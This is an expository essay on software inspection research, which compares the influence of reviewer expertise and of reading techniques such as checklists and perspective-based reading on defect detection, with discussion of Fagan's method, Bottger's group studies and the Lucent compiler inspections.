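# Reviewer expertise and reading technique in finding defects

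## What a reviewer does and what a reading technique prescribes

An inspection is a planned reading of a document or program by people other than its author, to find defects before anyone uses it. The readers are called reviewers, or inspectors in the older literature. Software companies have inspected requirements, designs, test plans and code since the 1970s, mainly because a defect costs more to repair the later it is found. Fagan set out the method at IBM in 1976 in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, and estimated that early repairs cost between a tenth and a hundredth as much as late ones.

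Reviewers who read the same text often find very different numbers of defects. The cause might be the procedure they follow or the reviewers themselves. Sauer, Jeffery, Land and Yetton argued in 2000 that individual expertise is the main cause.

### The steps of an inspection

Fagan's procedure has five operations. An overview introduces the team to the work. In preparation, each member studies the documents alone. At the inspection meeting, a "reader", usually the programmer who will write the code, paraphrases the design piece by piece while the others look for errors. A moderator records each error and keeps the team from hunting for solutions. In rework, the author fixes the errors, and in the follow-up, the moderator checks that all of them have been resolved. Fagan thought four people (moderator, designer, coder and tester) made a good team, and advised against meetings longer than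 two hours because teams found fewer errors after that.

He gave "education" as the purpose of preparation and left finding errors to the meeting. He noted that reviewers sometimes found flagrant errors while preparing on their own, but he did not expect them to find many.

Later researchers reversed this. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) describe the common procedure, in which reviewers prepare by searching for defects alone, then meet to collect what they found, and the author repairs the defects. They cite Humphrey's estimate that about 25 percent of defects are first found at the meeting, and a case study of 50 industrial design inspections in which Votta put the share at about 5 percent.

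Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, measured the faults both gained and lost through team meetings. Eighteen professional developers at Lucent Technologies read specifications alone for up to two hours and then met in teams of three. Faults first noticed at the meeting came to 5.0 percent of the document's known faults. Faults that a reviewer had found alone but the team never recorded came to 6.7 percent, perhaps because colleagues talked the reviewer out of them or the reviewer could not reconstruct the problem. The net effect of the meetings was indistinguishable from zero.

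These percentages slightly understate the meeting's usefulness because they are shares of all known faults. The professional teams reported only about 27 percent of those faults on average, so the gains amount to roughly a fifth of what a team reported. Porter and Votta also asked their reviewers to find faults during preparation, whereas Fagan in 1976 had asked his to understand the design. Meetings therefore add little when reviewers have already searched for faults during preparation.

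*An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) concludes from such results that defect detection is an individual activity. The meeting is for merging the reviewers' lists, documenting the real defects and discarding false positives, which are reported defects that turn out not to be real. Team size, the number of sessions and the timing of repairs make up the process structure, the way an organisation arranges the reading. Reviewers find most defects while reading alone, and skill and instructions are competing explanations for what they find at that stage.

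### Three ways of reading one requirement

A reading technique is a set of instructions on what to look for and how to go through the text. Basili (1997), in *Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies*, distinguishes a technique, which is a series of steps that takes skill and practice to do well, from a method, which is the management procedure around it. The method includes rules for when to apply the technique, when to stop and how to evaluate it. An inspection is a method in this sense, and Basili was concerned that organisations often adopt inspections without defining how reviewers should read.

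Consider an invented requirement for a grocery delivery service:

> A customer may cancel an order at any time before the delivery slot begins. If more than 24 hours remain, the system refunds the full price. If fewer than 24 hours remain, the system refunds half the price.

Its one defect is that neither refund rule covers a customer who cancels with exactly 24 hours left. Programmers will have to guess what should happen, and they may guess differently.

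In ad hoc reading, the reviewer has no prescribed technique and relies on personal judgment. Rainer and Pedersen (2004), in *A partial replication of Thelin et al.'s usage-based reading experiment*, treat it as the baseline that all other techniques are meant to improve on. A reviewer who once spent a day tracing a bug to a boundary value may stop at "more than" and "fewer than" in a refund policy that another reviewer finds sensible and reads past. Ad hoc reviewers in experiments sometimes get a little help. Porter and Votta gave theirs a classification of faults, divided into omissions (such as missing functionality) and commissions (such as ambiguous or inconsistent information). A reviewer with this classification knows that a missing case counts as a fault but still has to work out how to look for one.

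Checklist-based reading adds a list of questions or typical defects. Fagan's lists for IBM included "Are All Constants Defined?", and Porter and Votta mention a question about what happens when input arrives faster than the system can process it. Sabaliauskaite, Matsukawa and colleagues, in *An Experimental Comparison of Checklist-Based Reading and Perspective-Based Reading*, wrote a list of 20 questions with two components, "where to look" and "how to detect". With an item on that pattern, the reviewer would look at every rule with a numerical limit and check whether the text gives a result at the limit as well as on either side of it. A reviewer who applies that item to the refund rule finds the gap. If the list contains only "Are the requirements complete?", the review is close to ad hoc reading.

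Laitenberger and colleagues identify four weaknesses in checklists. Organisations build their lists from past defects, so a company that never recorded a boundary error may have no question about boundaries. Lists also tend to be long and seldom explain how to answer a given question. Reviewers do not have to write down their analysis, so a tick is no evidence that anyone tried the value 24 in the refund rule. And because every reviewer checks everything, each may be overwhelmed by detail. Laitenberger and colleagues were testing a rival technique when they listed these weaknesses, and a careful checklist author can fix some of them, as Sabaliauskaite and colleagues tried to do by stating where to look.

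The rival technique was perspective-based reading, which Basili, Green and colleagues (1996) applied to requirements documents in *The empirical investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*. Each team member reads in the role of one user of the document, such as a tester or designer, while carrying out a task from that role. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues say the written guide for a role has three parts: an introduction to the qualities that matter from that perspective, instructions for extracting the relevant information, and questions to answer along the way.

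Reviewers usually produce something written as part of the task. In *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000) had reviewers in the user role write use cases, which are step-by-step accounts of someone using the system. Reviewers in the designer role modelled the system's internal structure. Those in the tester role used equivalence partitioning, which meant sorting the possible inputs into ranges that the system should treat alike, as a basis for choosing tests.

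A tester might write down three cases for the refund rule. The expected result is a full refund with 25 hours left and half with 23 hours left, but the rule gives no result for exactly 24 hours, which is the defect. A reviewer in the user role might describe a customer who cancels two days ahead and gets the money back, and so miss the gap. A designer might draw a branch that reads "more than 24 hours, full refund; otherwise, half", and so repair the defect without noticing it. Advocates of the technique expect each role to catch defects that the others miss. The tester still needs some skill, because one who tries only 48 hours and 2 hours will miss the problem.

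### How researchers score a reviewer

To score a reviewer, a researcher compares the reviewer's reports with a list of defects known to be in the text. A report that matches the list is a hit. A known defect that the reviewer did not report is a miss, and a report of something that is not a defect is a false positive. Two measures follow:

Detection rate = hits ÷ known defects

Defects per hour = 60 × hits ÷ minutes spent

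Some researchers invert the second measure and report minutes per defect. Regnell and colleagues published the figures for each of their 30 students. The table shows two of these students, who both read the same 17-page specification of a cash machine in the role of the user.

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Known defects | 29 | 29 |
| Hits | 13 | 2 |
| Misses | 16 | 27 |
| Minutes spent | 195 | 295 |
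| Detection rate | 45% | 7% |
| Defects per hour | 4.0 | 0.4 |

These are the highest and lowest results in a group of five; the other three students found 7, 8 and 11 defects. Student A did better on both measures, but a reviewer can do better on one and worse on the other. In the study's other document, a parking garage specification with 30 known defects, one student found 11 in 185 minutes and another found 9 in 88 minutes. The first had the higher detection rate (37 percent against 30), but the second found more defects per hour (6.1 against 3.6). Which student an employer should prefer depends on how much a missed defect costs compared with an hour of reading.

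Neither measure penalises false positives. A reviewer who reported every sentence as defective would have a perfect detection rate, but somebody would have to read and reject all the false reports. Porter, Siy and colleagues therefore also recorded the percentage of each reviewer's reports that the meeting rejected.

Calculating the detection rate requires knowing how many defects the text contains, which nobody knows in ordinary work. Fagan's formula for efficiency divides the errors an inspection finds by all the errors present beforehand, a total he could only approximate afterwards. He reported 82 percent for one program at the insurer Aetna, after counting the errors that turned up in testing and in six months of use. That total leaves out any defect nobody had found by then.

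Porter, Siy and colleagues met the same difficulty when they studied inspections of a compiler that Lucent was building, and considered three substitutes. The first was to assume that all code has the same density of defects, which is convenient but inaccurate. The second was to track the code through testing and use, which takes until well after the project ends. The third, called capture-recapture, was to estimate the total from the overlap between reviewers, since two people who independently find mostly the same defects have probably missed few. This failed because their reviewers often found completely different defects.

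A manager also cannot simply ask reviewers how thorough they were. Basili describes an experiment in which 32 people looked for faults in three small programs, using code reading and two forms of testing. They correctly estimated that they had found about half the faults by reading the code, but wrongly believed that they had found nearly all of them by testing the programs against the requirements.

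Experimenters therefore use texts with a known set of defects. Some or all of these may be seeded defects, which are known defects that someone has placed or left in the text so that a reviewer's finds can be scored. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues inserted 15 into their design documents. Porter and Votta inserted none and relied on the 42 and 26 faults they had found in two specifications. Rainer and Pedersen reused a design document with 38 faults. Of these, 28 had arisen while it was being written, the developer had planted 8, and 2 had come to light only when students inspected the document in an earlier experiment.

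As those last two faults suggest, a list of known defects can be incomplete. If a reviewer finds a real defect that the experimenters overlooked, the report is counted as a false positive. This error is likely to affect the best reviewers most. Regnell and colleagues, who kept another laboratory's list so that their results would be comparable, acknowledged the risk but judged that only a few of the rejected reports were questionable.

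### What "expertise" can mean

Writers on inspection use "experience" and "expertise" loosely, which matters when deciding whom to hire. Task expertise is skill at the reading task, and it shows in the defects a person finds. Years of experience measure only how long someone has held a certain kind of job. Knowledge of the subject matter is separate from both. A former manager of a delivery service, for example, might know that customers get a reminder exactly 24 hours before their slot, so the missing case in the refund rule would come up every day. Training in a technique means having been taught a particular way to read, such as testing the values at a boundary. A programmer with ten years in the job may have neither the manager's knowledge nor the training, and may or may not be good at finding defects.

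Reviewers can be senior and trained in inspection without knowing the programming language well. On Lucent's compiler project, all 11 members of the regular reviewer pool had been with the organisation for at least five years and had taken inspection training within the previous five. But most of them had worked mainly in C and the compiler was in C++, so they had only modest knowledge of the language. We cannot tell from any of this how well each of them could find defects.

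Questionnaires have the same limitation. Regnell and colleagues asked students to rate their experience from 1 (none) to 5 (used on multiple projects in industry), once for the general role and once for its specific modelling technique. Separating the two was sensible, but both ratings measure exposure. Fagan had already noticed that competent programmers do not automatically find errors when told to look and have to be taught or prompted.

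If a task expert is defined as someone who finds many defects, the claim that experts find more defects is true by definition. It becomes informative only when researchers measure reviewers' skill on one text and use it to predict their results on another.

Long AI work is output of an AI system that takes a person hours to check, such as a report, a proof, a codebase change or a research project. Someone who must have it checked can spend money on finding better reviewers, training the ones already available, or writing better instructions for whoever does the reading. Instructions are the cheapest of these to extend to more reviewers, because a good checklist costs the same to write for two reviewers as for two hundred, while good reviewers have to be found and paid one at a time.

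## The theory that expertise drives review performance

In *The effectiveness of software development technical reviews*, Sauer, Jeffery and colleagues (2000) identified the task expertise of individual reviewers as the primary driver of review performance, which is an argument for spending mainly on people. "Technical review" is their umbrella term for inspections and the other kinds of review that software engineers use to find defects. They applied the behavioral theory of group performance, which comes from outside software engineering and explains a group's results by its members' abilities and how the group uses them. They inferred that organisations should reconsider how they manage reviews.

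Hungerford and Hevner (1997), in *Team Synergy in Software Inspections*, searched the literature and found no research that looked at inspections from the perspective of group behavior theory. They thought this gap mattered because researchers had studied particular inspections in particular settings. Without a representative sample, only a theory of what happens in an inspection could justify applying one company's results to another. Votta's finding that meetings turn up few new defects, for example, might hold everywhere or might be peculiar to the inspections he studied.

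### What makes a group good at a task

Yetton, who co-wrote the 2000 paper, had earlier supervised a doctoral thesis on this question, Bottger's *Group composition and performance* (1981). Bottger argued that researchers had long treated interaction between members as the decisive influence on a group's results and had neglected the members' ability at the task. Few studies, he objected, showed that training in group dynamics made groups perform better. His four studies involved 400 people, who worked alone, in one of 70 groups, or both.

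Every study used the NASA moon exercise. Participants imagine they have crash-landed on the moon and rank 15 pieces of salvaged equipment by their importance for survival. The scorer adds up the differences between their ranking and NASA's. Oxygen comes first on NASA's list and matches come last, since they will not burn without air. People can do the exercise alone or as a group that agrees on one ranking, so researchers can score individuals and groups on the same scale.

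Bottger's first study concerned group size. Performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of members:

Performance = a + b × log(group size)

Here *a* is the performance of one person and *b* is the benefit of adding more. Every doubling of the group brings the same improvement, so going from four members to eight helps only as much as going from two to four. Bottger also found that the slope *b* was steeper, meaning that adding people helped more, when the members were able and when the group combined their views more rationally.

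In his second study, Bottger looked at a team's decision scheme, which is the way it combines its members' views. He split a team's performance into a part that depends on who is in the team and a part that depends on how the team processes what its members know. Members' average ability determined the first part. The second depended on how closely the team came to a rational scheme that gives members unequal weight.

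Giving more weight to an able member's view can improve a group's answer even when no one learns anything new. NASA ranks the magnetic compass 14th because it is nearly useless on the moon. Suppose one able member also ranks it 14th, and two others rank it 4th and 6th. If the group averages the three ranks, the compass lands at 8, which is six places off. If the able member's view counts for 60 percent and each of the others for 20, it lands at 10.4, which is less than four places off.

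To weight members this way, a group has to recognise who is good. Bottger found in his third study that groups achieve the rational scheme only when members participate in proportion to their expertise. He also found that members' perceived influence depended mainly on how much they participated, while their actual influence depended mainly on expertise. If a manager asks a team who contributed most, the team may therefore name the member who talked most.

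In the fourth study, Bottger trained people individually in the task. The training improved their ability, their groups' performance, and how the groups worked together and combined their views. He concluded that group performance depends on members' task expertise and the strategies a group has for using it. Sauer and colleagues later reached a very similar conclusion about software reviews.

### Applying the theory to a review

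In a review, group members' expertise determines which defects they find while reading alone, group size determines how many people look for each defect, and the decision scheme determines which of their reports the team accepts.

Size and expertise interact here much as they did in the moon exercise, but the arithmetic differs. Reviewers pool their lists, so a team finds every defect that at least one member finds. If each reviewer has the same chance *p* of finding any given defect, independently of the others, a team of *n* reviewers will find on average a share of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ of the defects. The table shows this share for weak reviewers who each find 10 percent of the defects and for able ones who each find 30 percent.

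| Reviewers pooled | Weak reviewers (10% each) | Able reviewers (30% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 19% | 51% |
| 4 | 34% | 76% |
| 8 | 57% | 94% |

Going from one reviewer to four adds 46 percentage points if the reviewers are able and 24 if they are weak, which resembles Bottger's steeper slope. Going from four to eight reverses the pattern, adding only 18 points for able reviewers and 23 for weak ones, because the able reviewers have fewer defects left to find. It takes about four weak reviewers to do slightly better than one able reviewer. The independence assumption also overstates the performance of large teams, since some defects are hard for everyone and extra reviewers tend to miss the same ones.

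The decision scheme applies when the team meets to go through the reports. Hungerford and Hevner place group decisions on a continuum from judgmental to intellective issues. Judgmental issues have no correct answer, and groups generally settle them by some form of consensus. Intellective issues have a demonstrably correct answer, and groups generally get them right if any member proposes that answer. Hungerford and Hevner considered questions about software correctness to be almost always intellective. For example, a reviewer who notices that the refund rule leaves out customers who cancel with exactly 24 hours to go can convince the others by asking what such a customer would get back.

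If they are right, the meeting can accept a correct report, but it can add to the total number of defects found only when members learn something from each other and spot a defect that none of them had seen before. The main way to improve the result is then to make it more likely that at least one person sees each defect while reading. An organisation can do that by adding readers, with diminishing returns, or by using better ones.

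Sauer and colleagues set out a program of research, with propositions for others to test. Some explain review performance, and others identify ways to improve it by drawing on the strengths of individuals and of groups. In *Do Individuals' Experience and Task Training Really Affect Software Review Performance?*, Wong and Wilson (2003) tested two of Sauer and colleagues' claims, that expertise is a key driver of review performance and that task training can improve how individuals perform. Sauer and colleagues also stressed the importance of understanding expertise in reading software, which would be necessary to select for it or teach it.

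### Land's experiments on COBOL code

Land, the third author, ran two experiments that help show what individuals and groups each do well. In *Software group reviews and the impact of procedural roles on defect detection performance*, Land's 2000 doctoral thesis, reviewers searched programs in COBOL, a language common in business software, first alone and then in groups. Land counted the true defects and false positives at each stage.

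In Land's experiments, groups found more true defects than the average individual, but no more than "nominal groups", which researchers create by merging the lists of several people who worked separately and removing the duplicates. A nominal group has as many readers as a real group but no meeting, so comparing the two isolates what the meeting adds. A manager who instead compares a team of four with a typical member will conclude that the meeting was worthwhile, even though most of the advantage may come from having four people read the code.

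Meetings did help groups filter false positives out of the individuals' findings, whereas merging the individuals' lists keeps every mistaken report. Since individuals discover the defects and groups are useful for checking individual reports, a team could have people search separately and meet only to go through the reports that somebody doubts.

Land also observed a "plurality effect", in which defects that two or more reviewers had found independently were likely to survive the meeting. This is in tension with Hungerford and Hevner's claim that one member with the right answer is enough. If a second reviewer's support makes a difference, meetings presumably lose some correct reports made by only one reviewer. Porter and Votta's professional teams did lose such faults, about as many as their meetings gained. Such losses would affect the best reviewers most, because they are the most likely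 to find defects that nobody else has found. An organisation that hires an expert and then requires a colleague to second each report could lose much of the benefit of that expertise.

The thesis also examined roles, comparing groups that had a moderator, a reader and a recorder with groups that had none. Many companies prescribe these roles, but nobody had validated them empirically. Land found that the roles brought limited benefits, mainly by getting the group to consider each individual's findings systematically, so that fewer were overlooked. Groups with roles also reported more new false positives, meaning ones that no member had brought to the meeting. Land suggested that including the author of the code might help with this.

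Land found that participants' ability to detect defects was low overall, and suggested that reading techniques might help. So the research group that considered expertise most important was open to using instructions to make up for a lack of it. Participants' low ability also limits what the experiments can show about meetings, because weak reviewers may have little to teach each other, and a meeting of strong reviewers with different specialities might produce more.

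### How much evidence the theory had

The 2000 paper by Sauer and colleagues proposed a theory and an agenda for testing it, but researchers have since cited it as though it had established its main claim. Cooper (2010), in *Empirical Investigations Supporting an Extensible, Theoretical Approach to Understanding Software Inspections*, writes that expertise "has been identified as a principal driver of inspection performance", and cites Sauer and colleagues alongside a 2009 experiment, which is a different kind of support.

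They had some experimental work of their own to build on. Land, Sauer and Jeffery published a laboratory experiment on program code and a replication in 1997, both listed in Land's published summary of the thesis (2002). Their titles suggest that both were about whether reviewing in groups gives an advantage in finding defects. Land's thesis likewise varied meetings and roles. None of this work was designed to compare skilled and unskilled reviewers on the same code, which would be the most direct test of the claim about expertise.

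The support was therefore indirect. Meetings added no true defects beyond the pooled lists, and roles added little, which leaves individual reading as the remaining explanation. But both the reader and the instructions vary at that stage, and neither the experiments on meetings and roles nor the moon exercise can separate their effects. Bottger showed that ability matters to groups, but he did not compare it with different ways of reading a document.

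In *An Extension of the Behavioral Theory of Group Performance in Software Development Technical Reviews*, Land, Wong and Jeffery (2003), two of whom had co-written the original theory, acknowledged that it had not considered how the inspection process or the inspected document might affect the structure of the model. They added the quality attributes of the product, the prescribed review procedures that researchers had developed by then, and a more detailed account of the inspectors' technical and nontechnical characteristics. The original omission is serious for anyone who wants to use the 2000 paper to choose between better reviewers and better instructions, because a model that leaves out the procedure cannot be used to show that the procedure matters less.

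The best defence of the theory is that researchers needed one to make sense of their experiments. Cooper describes a literature in which one technique does better in some studies and worse in others, and notes that Jeffery, writing with Scott in 2002, blamed these contradictions on the lack of inspection theory. If skill varies widely between reviewers and experimenters do not measure it, a modest advantage for one technique could appear or disappear depending on who was in each group. Sauer and colleagues gave researchers a specific reason to measure skill, so their paper is a valuable guide to what to test, even though it leaves the size of the effect open.

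An early test by Wong and Wilson did not support the theory. They asked 192 information systems undergraduates to spend an hour looking for defects in a design document, and found no significant relationship between the training in software review that students reported and the number of true defects they found. In a companion paper on the same task, *Does Task Training Really Affect Group Performance?*, Wong and Wilson put the students into 48 groups of four and again found no benefit from training. The groups' training had a correlation of −0.46 with net defects, meaning true defects minus false positives and incomplete reports.

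This is weak evidence against the theory. Only 36 of the 192 students (about 19 percent) had any training in review, and it averaged two and a half hours. The training was not assigned at random and could have been formal or informal. Wong and Wilson report a correlation of 0.21 between training and true defects as insignificant, but one of 0.18 between experience of reviewing and true defects as significant. With 192 students, both would be significant. They probably calculated the correlation for training among only the 36 trained students. If so, they tested whether a few more hours of training made a difference, but didn't compare trained students with untrained ones. Wong and Wilson suspected that the students had lacked appropriate training, and suggested that a reading technique such as perspective-based reading might have helped.

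### Whether the moon exercise resembles defect search

The moon exercise gives participants all 15 items, and they only have to rank them. Reviewers get no list of defects, so most of the difficulty is in noticing that something is wrong, especially when the defect is an omission, such as a missing rule for cancellations at exactly 24 hours. Someone could be excellent at weighing known options and still miss that omission.

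The tasks also combine people's contributions differently. When a group averages rankings, one person's error can cancel another's, but a poor member can make the result worse. When reviewers pool their lists, a member who finds no real defects does no harm beyond the time colleagues spend on any false positives. The tasks also require different expertise. Few participants know much about surviving on the moon, so most have to rely on general knowledge and reasoning, while a reviewer may have years of experience with one programming language or line of business.

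These are good reasons not to expect the slope of Bottger's line to hold for code. But the differences in how contributions combine may strengthen the case for expertise. *The role of star performers in software design teams* (Volmer and Sonnentag, 2011) uses an older classification of group tasks by the psychologist Ivan Steiner. A group's performance is the sum of its members' contributions in an additive task, depends on the weakest member in a conjunctive task, and depends on the strongest in a disjunctive task. Finding any one defect is disjunctive, because only one reviewer needs to see it. Strong members should therefore count for at least as much in a defect search as in a ranking exercise, where the group may average their rankings with everyone else's.

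This favours a single star reviewer only if the same person is strongest on every defect. Cooper doubts that expertise works that way. He thinks someone may be an expert on some kinds of defect and a novice on others. He is particularly concerned with programs in which the code for one purpose is scattered across several files, and argues that a reviewer may follow some of these designs well and others poorly. A team with complementary strengths could then do better than its best member.

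Evidence suggests that groups can outperform their best member. Hungerford and Hevner describe a study by Michaelsen and colleagues of 222 student groups, whose members took six course tests alone and then again together. The groups scored 21.2 percent above their average member and 8.8 percent above their best one, and 215 of the 222 beat their best member. In a follow-up with 50 groups, Watson and colleagues found that the gain from working together grew over time. These results are a strong counterexample to the claim, which psychologists had often made, that a group can do no better than its best member.

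Results in which a group beats its best member are weaker evidence against the theory of Sauer and colleagues than they might seem. If one student knows the answer to question 3 on a course test and another knows the answer to question 7, the group will easily beat its best member as long as it recognises correct answers when it hears them. Reviewers who merge lists of different defects gain in the same way, without any special benefit from discussion. Expertise still drives the result in both cases, but it is spread over several people. Someone assembling a team should therefore choose a reviewer for what he or she would add to the others, which may mean passing over the person with the second-highest score.

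Volmer and Sonnentag's own study provides some evidence from working software teams. They studied 96 engineers in 20 German teams that had existed for almost four years on average. Supervisors rated each engineer on six aspects of the job, including technical knowledge and problem solving. A year later, executives rated the teams' performance. The score of a team's top-rated member predicted the team's performance even after accounting for the average score of the other members. The teams' work is much closer to a review than the moon exercise, although designing software involves much more than finding defects, and twenty teams is a small sample.

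### Whether "expertise" explains anything

A more basic worry is the circularity of defining experts as people who find many defects and then crediting their finds to expertise.

The theory can be tested at the level of the group, because a researcher can score the members working alone and then score the group, and the two results may differ. The group might ignore its best member or follow its loudest. Bottger's conclusion that performance depends on members' expertise and on how groups use it could therefore have turned out false. In a software review, however, reviewers find most defects before the group meets, and at that stage an individual's expertise and performance look like the same thing.

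Volmer and Sonnentag use the psychologist Anders Ericsson's definition of experts as people "consistently able to exhibit superior performance for representative tasks in a domain". Consistency matters because a reviewer might do well on one document through luck, an easy set of defects or a good night's sleep. If the ranking of reviewers changed completely from one text to another, there would be no general reviewing expertise, and the theory would be wrong.

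For expertise to be the primary influence on review performance, it must also matter more than the other influences. Even if reviewers differ consistently, those differences might be small compared with the effects of the document, the time available or the reading technique. To test the claim, researchers have to measure several of these influences together and estimate how much of the variation in results each accounts for, as Porter, Siy and colleagues tried to do for the compiler inspections at Lucent.

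Researchers can also avoid this circularity by measuring expertise by something other than the defects a person finds. Volmer and Sonnentag used supervisors' ratings from a year earlier. These ratings preceded the result and came from a largely independent source, although a supervisor's opinion of an engineer and an executive's opinion of the team may both reflect the same reputation. Years of experience are easier to obtain, but Cooper calls experience merely a proxy for expertise, and it was a weak one in Wong and Wilson's data.

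Researchers can also watch how people read. Cooper cites an experiment by Hungerford and colleagues (2004) in which reviewers who switched rapidly between related design diagrams found more defects than those who concentrated on one diagram at a time. An observer can record this switching without knowing how many defects anyone found, so it could serve as an independent sign of expertise. It would also help explain why experts do well, since many defects are inconsistencies between two diagrams that each look fine alone.

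This kind of explanation blurs the distinction between expertise and technique. If experts find more defects because they keep comparing diagrams, a manager can instruct every reviewer to do the same, and part of their expertise becomes technique. This works only for the parts of the skill that can be written as instructions. A novice told to switch between diagrams may still not know which details should match.

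## How much of the difference lies with the reviewer

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, analysed 88 code inspections at Lucent to find out why some found many more defects than others. Two of the reviewers accounted for about 18 percent of the variation. Process structure, such as team size and the number of sessions, accounted for about 2 percent. This is good evidence that an organisation should care more about who reviews the code than about how it structures the inspections. Every reviewer read ad hoc, so the study provides little evidence on whether reviewers matter more than reading techniques.

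### How the inspections worked

The data came from an experiment on Lucent's compiler project from June 1994 to December 1995. Siy, then a doctoral student, joined the development team to run it. Whenever a programmer finished a piece of code, about 300 lines on average, Siy randomly chose an inspection structure and randomly drew reviewers from the pool of 11. Six of the 11 were building the compiler and five worked on other projects.

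Each team had one, two or four reviewers. Code went through either one session of reading and meeting or two sessions with different teams. In some of the two-session inspections, the programmer had to repair the defects the first team found before the second team started.

The random draw matters because a manager might have assigned the best reviewers to the hardest code, making it impossible to separate the reviewers' skill from the difficulty of the code. The draw also meant that any improvement in the reviewers' skill over the 18 months was spread across the different structures.

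Reviewers read with no checklist and no assigned role such as tester or user. Afterwards the researchers counted only "true defects", which required a change to how the program ran. According to Porter and colleagues' report of the original experiment, only 18 percent of the issues recorded at meetings were true defects, while 60 percent concerned readability or coding standards and 22 percent needed no change. The total number of true defects was unknown, so the researchers measured success by the number found.

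The experiment had found no significant benefit from larger teams, extra sessions or repairs between sessions, except that a lone reviewer found fewer defects than a team of two or four. But results varied widely among inspections with the same structure. The researchers wanted to know what caused this variation and whether the variation had hidden an effect of structure.

### Dividing up the variation

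They used a Poisson model, a form of regression suited to counts because it never predicts a negative number. Their final version was:

log(expected defects) = *a* + functionality + *b* × log(code size) + *c* × (B present) + *d* × (F present)

"Functionality" is the part of the compiler that the code belongs to, such as the parser or the code generator. B and F are two of the 11 reviewers, and each "present" term equals 1 if that person was on the team and 0 otherwise. Because the model predicts the logarithm of the count, a reviewer's presence multiplies the expected number of defects. If *c* were 0.7, having B on the team would roughly double that number.

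Porter and colleagues then added the structure variables to this model and calculated a sum of squares for each factor, which measures how much of the variation the factor accounts for. A factor's variance share is its sum of squares divided by the total. The table groups their figures, and its third column shows how many separate quantities the model had to estimate for each factor. This number matters because any extra quantity improves the fit a little by chance.

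| Factor | Sum of squares | Quantities estimated | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process structure | 7.78 | 4 | 2% |
| Code size | 59.63 | 1 | 16% |
| Functionality | 43.76 | 7 | 12% |
| Reviewers B and F | 67.27 | 2 | 18% |
| Unexplained | 192.11 | – | 52% |

The shares are approximate because the researchers calculated each factor's sum by adding that factor to the model last. When two factors overlap, neither sum includes the variation that both could explain.

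Even 2 percent overstates the effect of process structure. The unexplained variation is about 2.6 for each of the 73 remaining degrees of freedom, so four columns of random numbers would have explained about 10.5 on average, more than the 7.78 that process structure explained. These data therefore show no sign that team size, sessions or repairs affected the number of defects found once the model accounts for the code and the two reviewers.

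Summaries of the study combine the reviewers' share of the variation with the code's, which makes the reviewers' share easy to misread. Porter and Votta's 1997 magazine article, *What Makes Inspections Work?*, reports that "inputs" explained 50 percent of the variation and structure 3 percent. The inputs are the code's size, its functionality and the reviewers, and the code accounts for more than half of the 50 percent. Quoting the full 50 percent as the reviewers' effect nearly triples it.

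However, longer code and harder parts of the compiler probably had more defects to begin with, and that part of the variation doesn't reflect how well reviewers read. Setting aside code size and functionality, B and F account for about 25 percent of the remaining variation, and structure for about 3 percent.

### Whether 18 percent is the right figure

The researchers identified reviewers B and F through stepwise selection, which adds or drops one factor at a time according to how much it improves the fit, rather than choosing them in advance. They started with all 11 reviewers, the structure variables and several characteristics of the code. The first model kept six reviewers and nearly all the other factors. When they required a larger improvement from each factor, only B, F, code size and project phase remained. They then replaced phase with functionality because the two overlapped and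 functionality was easier to interpret.

Picking the strongest predictors from a long list exaggerates their strength, since some will have come top partly by luck. But luck is unlikely to explain all of the effect here. The probability of a result as strong as reviewer B's arising by chance was 0.0007, and for reviewer F it was 0.0005. Both stay below 0.01 when multiplied by 11, the number of reviewers who could have come top. B and F also reappeared as predictors when the researchers modelled the 233 individual preparation reports and the 130 meetings separately. This gives some reassurance, but it isn't independent confirmation because the reports and meetings came from the same 88 inspections.

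The 18 percent may also underestimate how much reviewers matter in general. It covers two people, and any differences among the other nine are part of the unexplained half. Those differences were probably not zero, because the model of individual preparation also kept reviewers E and J.

Team size complicates the comparison further. If Siy had drawn every team from the full pool, a team of four would have had a 62 percent chance of including B or F, against 18 percent for a lone reviewer. Part of a large team's advantage may be its better chance of including a good reviewer, and the table does not count that part as an effect of team size.

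B or F may have seemed to find more defects because of which code that person reviewed. Both were among the six people building the compiler, and programmers did not review their own code. One of the six wrote 35 of the 88 pieces of code, and reviewers reported the fewest defects in that person's work. If that programmer was B or F, he or she would have missed many of the inspections that found few defects, and so would have seemed to find more defects even with ordinary skill. The published tables label authors by number and reviewers by letter, so a reader cannot match them. Including functionality in the model removes some of this bias, because the programmers specialised in different parts of the compiler, but perhaps not all.

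Knowledge of the project might also explain what set B and F apart. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the four other compiler developers had similar exposure and the final model dropped them.

In 15 of the inspections, two teams of two people read the same code separately, and most of the time they found nearly the same number of defects. If the choice of people mattered a great deal, we might expect bigger gaps. Random pairing probably explains some of the similarity, since a strong reviewer paired with a weak one can do about as well as two average reviewers. Porter and Votta also note that teams that read the same code had few defects in common, so similar totals don't mean the teams were interchangeable.

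These results come from one project, in one programming language, at one company, and Porter and colleagues asked others to replicate the work before drawing general conclusions. The evidence is strong enough to say that differences between some reviewers at Lucent mattered more than the structure did, but the 18 percent figure is too imprecise to assume it would hold elsewhere.

### What the study counts as the reviewer

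The Lucent model has no term for how each person read, so the effect of any useful habit, such as comparing each function with the design, became part of the reviewer's share or the unexplained variation. Part of the 18 percent may therefore reflect habits that reviewers could learn from instructions.

The researchers' breakdown of what each person reported suggests that habits differed. Reviewers H and I raised few issues of any kind. J and K raised many, but most were rejected at the meetings. E and G also raised many, mostly about readability and standards. Some of these problems look easier to fix than a lack of skill. E might have found more true defects if told to ignore comments and formatting, while H might have needed more time or more knowledge of C++.

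Reviewers in the compiler team raised more issues on average than the outsiders, and a very high percentage of those issues concerned maintenance. Porter and colleagues suggest that the team members cared more about the code's long-term upkeep because they would have to keep working with it. If so, their lists reflect a different idea of what the review was for, which a clear instruction could have changed.

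The researchers concluded that better techniques for detecting defects, not better structures, were the key to improving inspections. They also thought organisations might benefit from selecting the right reviewers, or from studying the implicit techniques that the best reviewers use.

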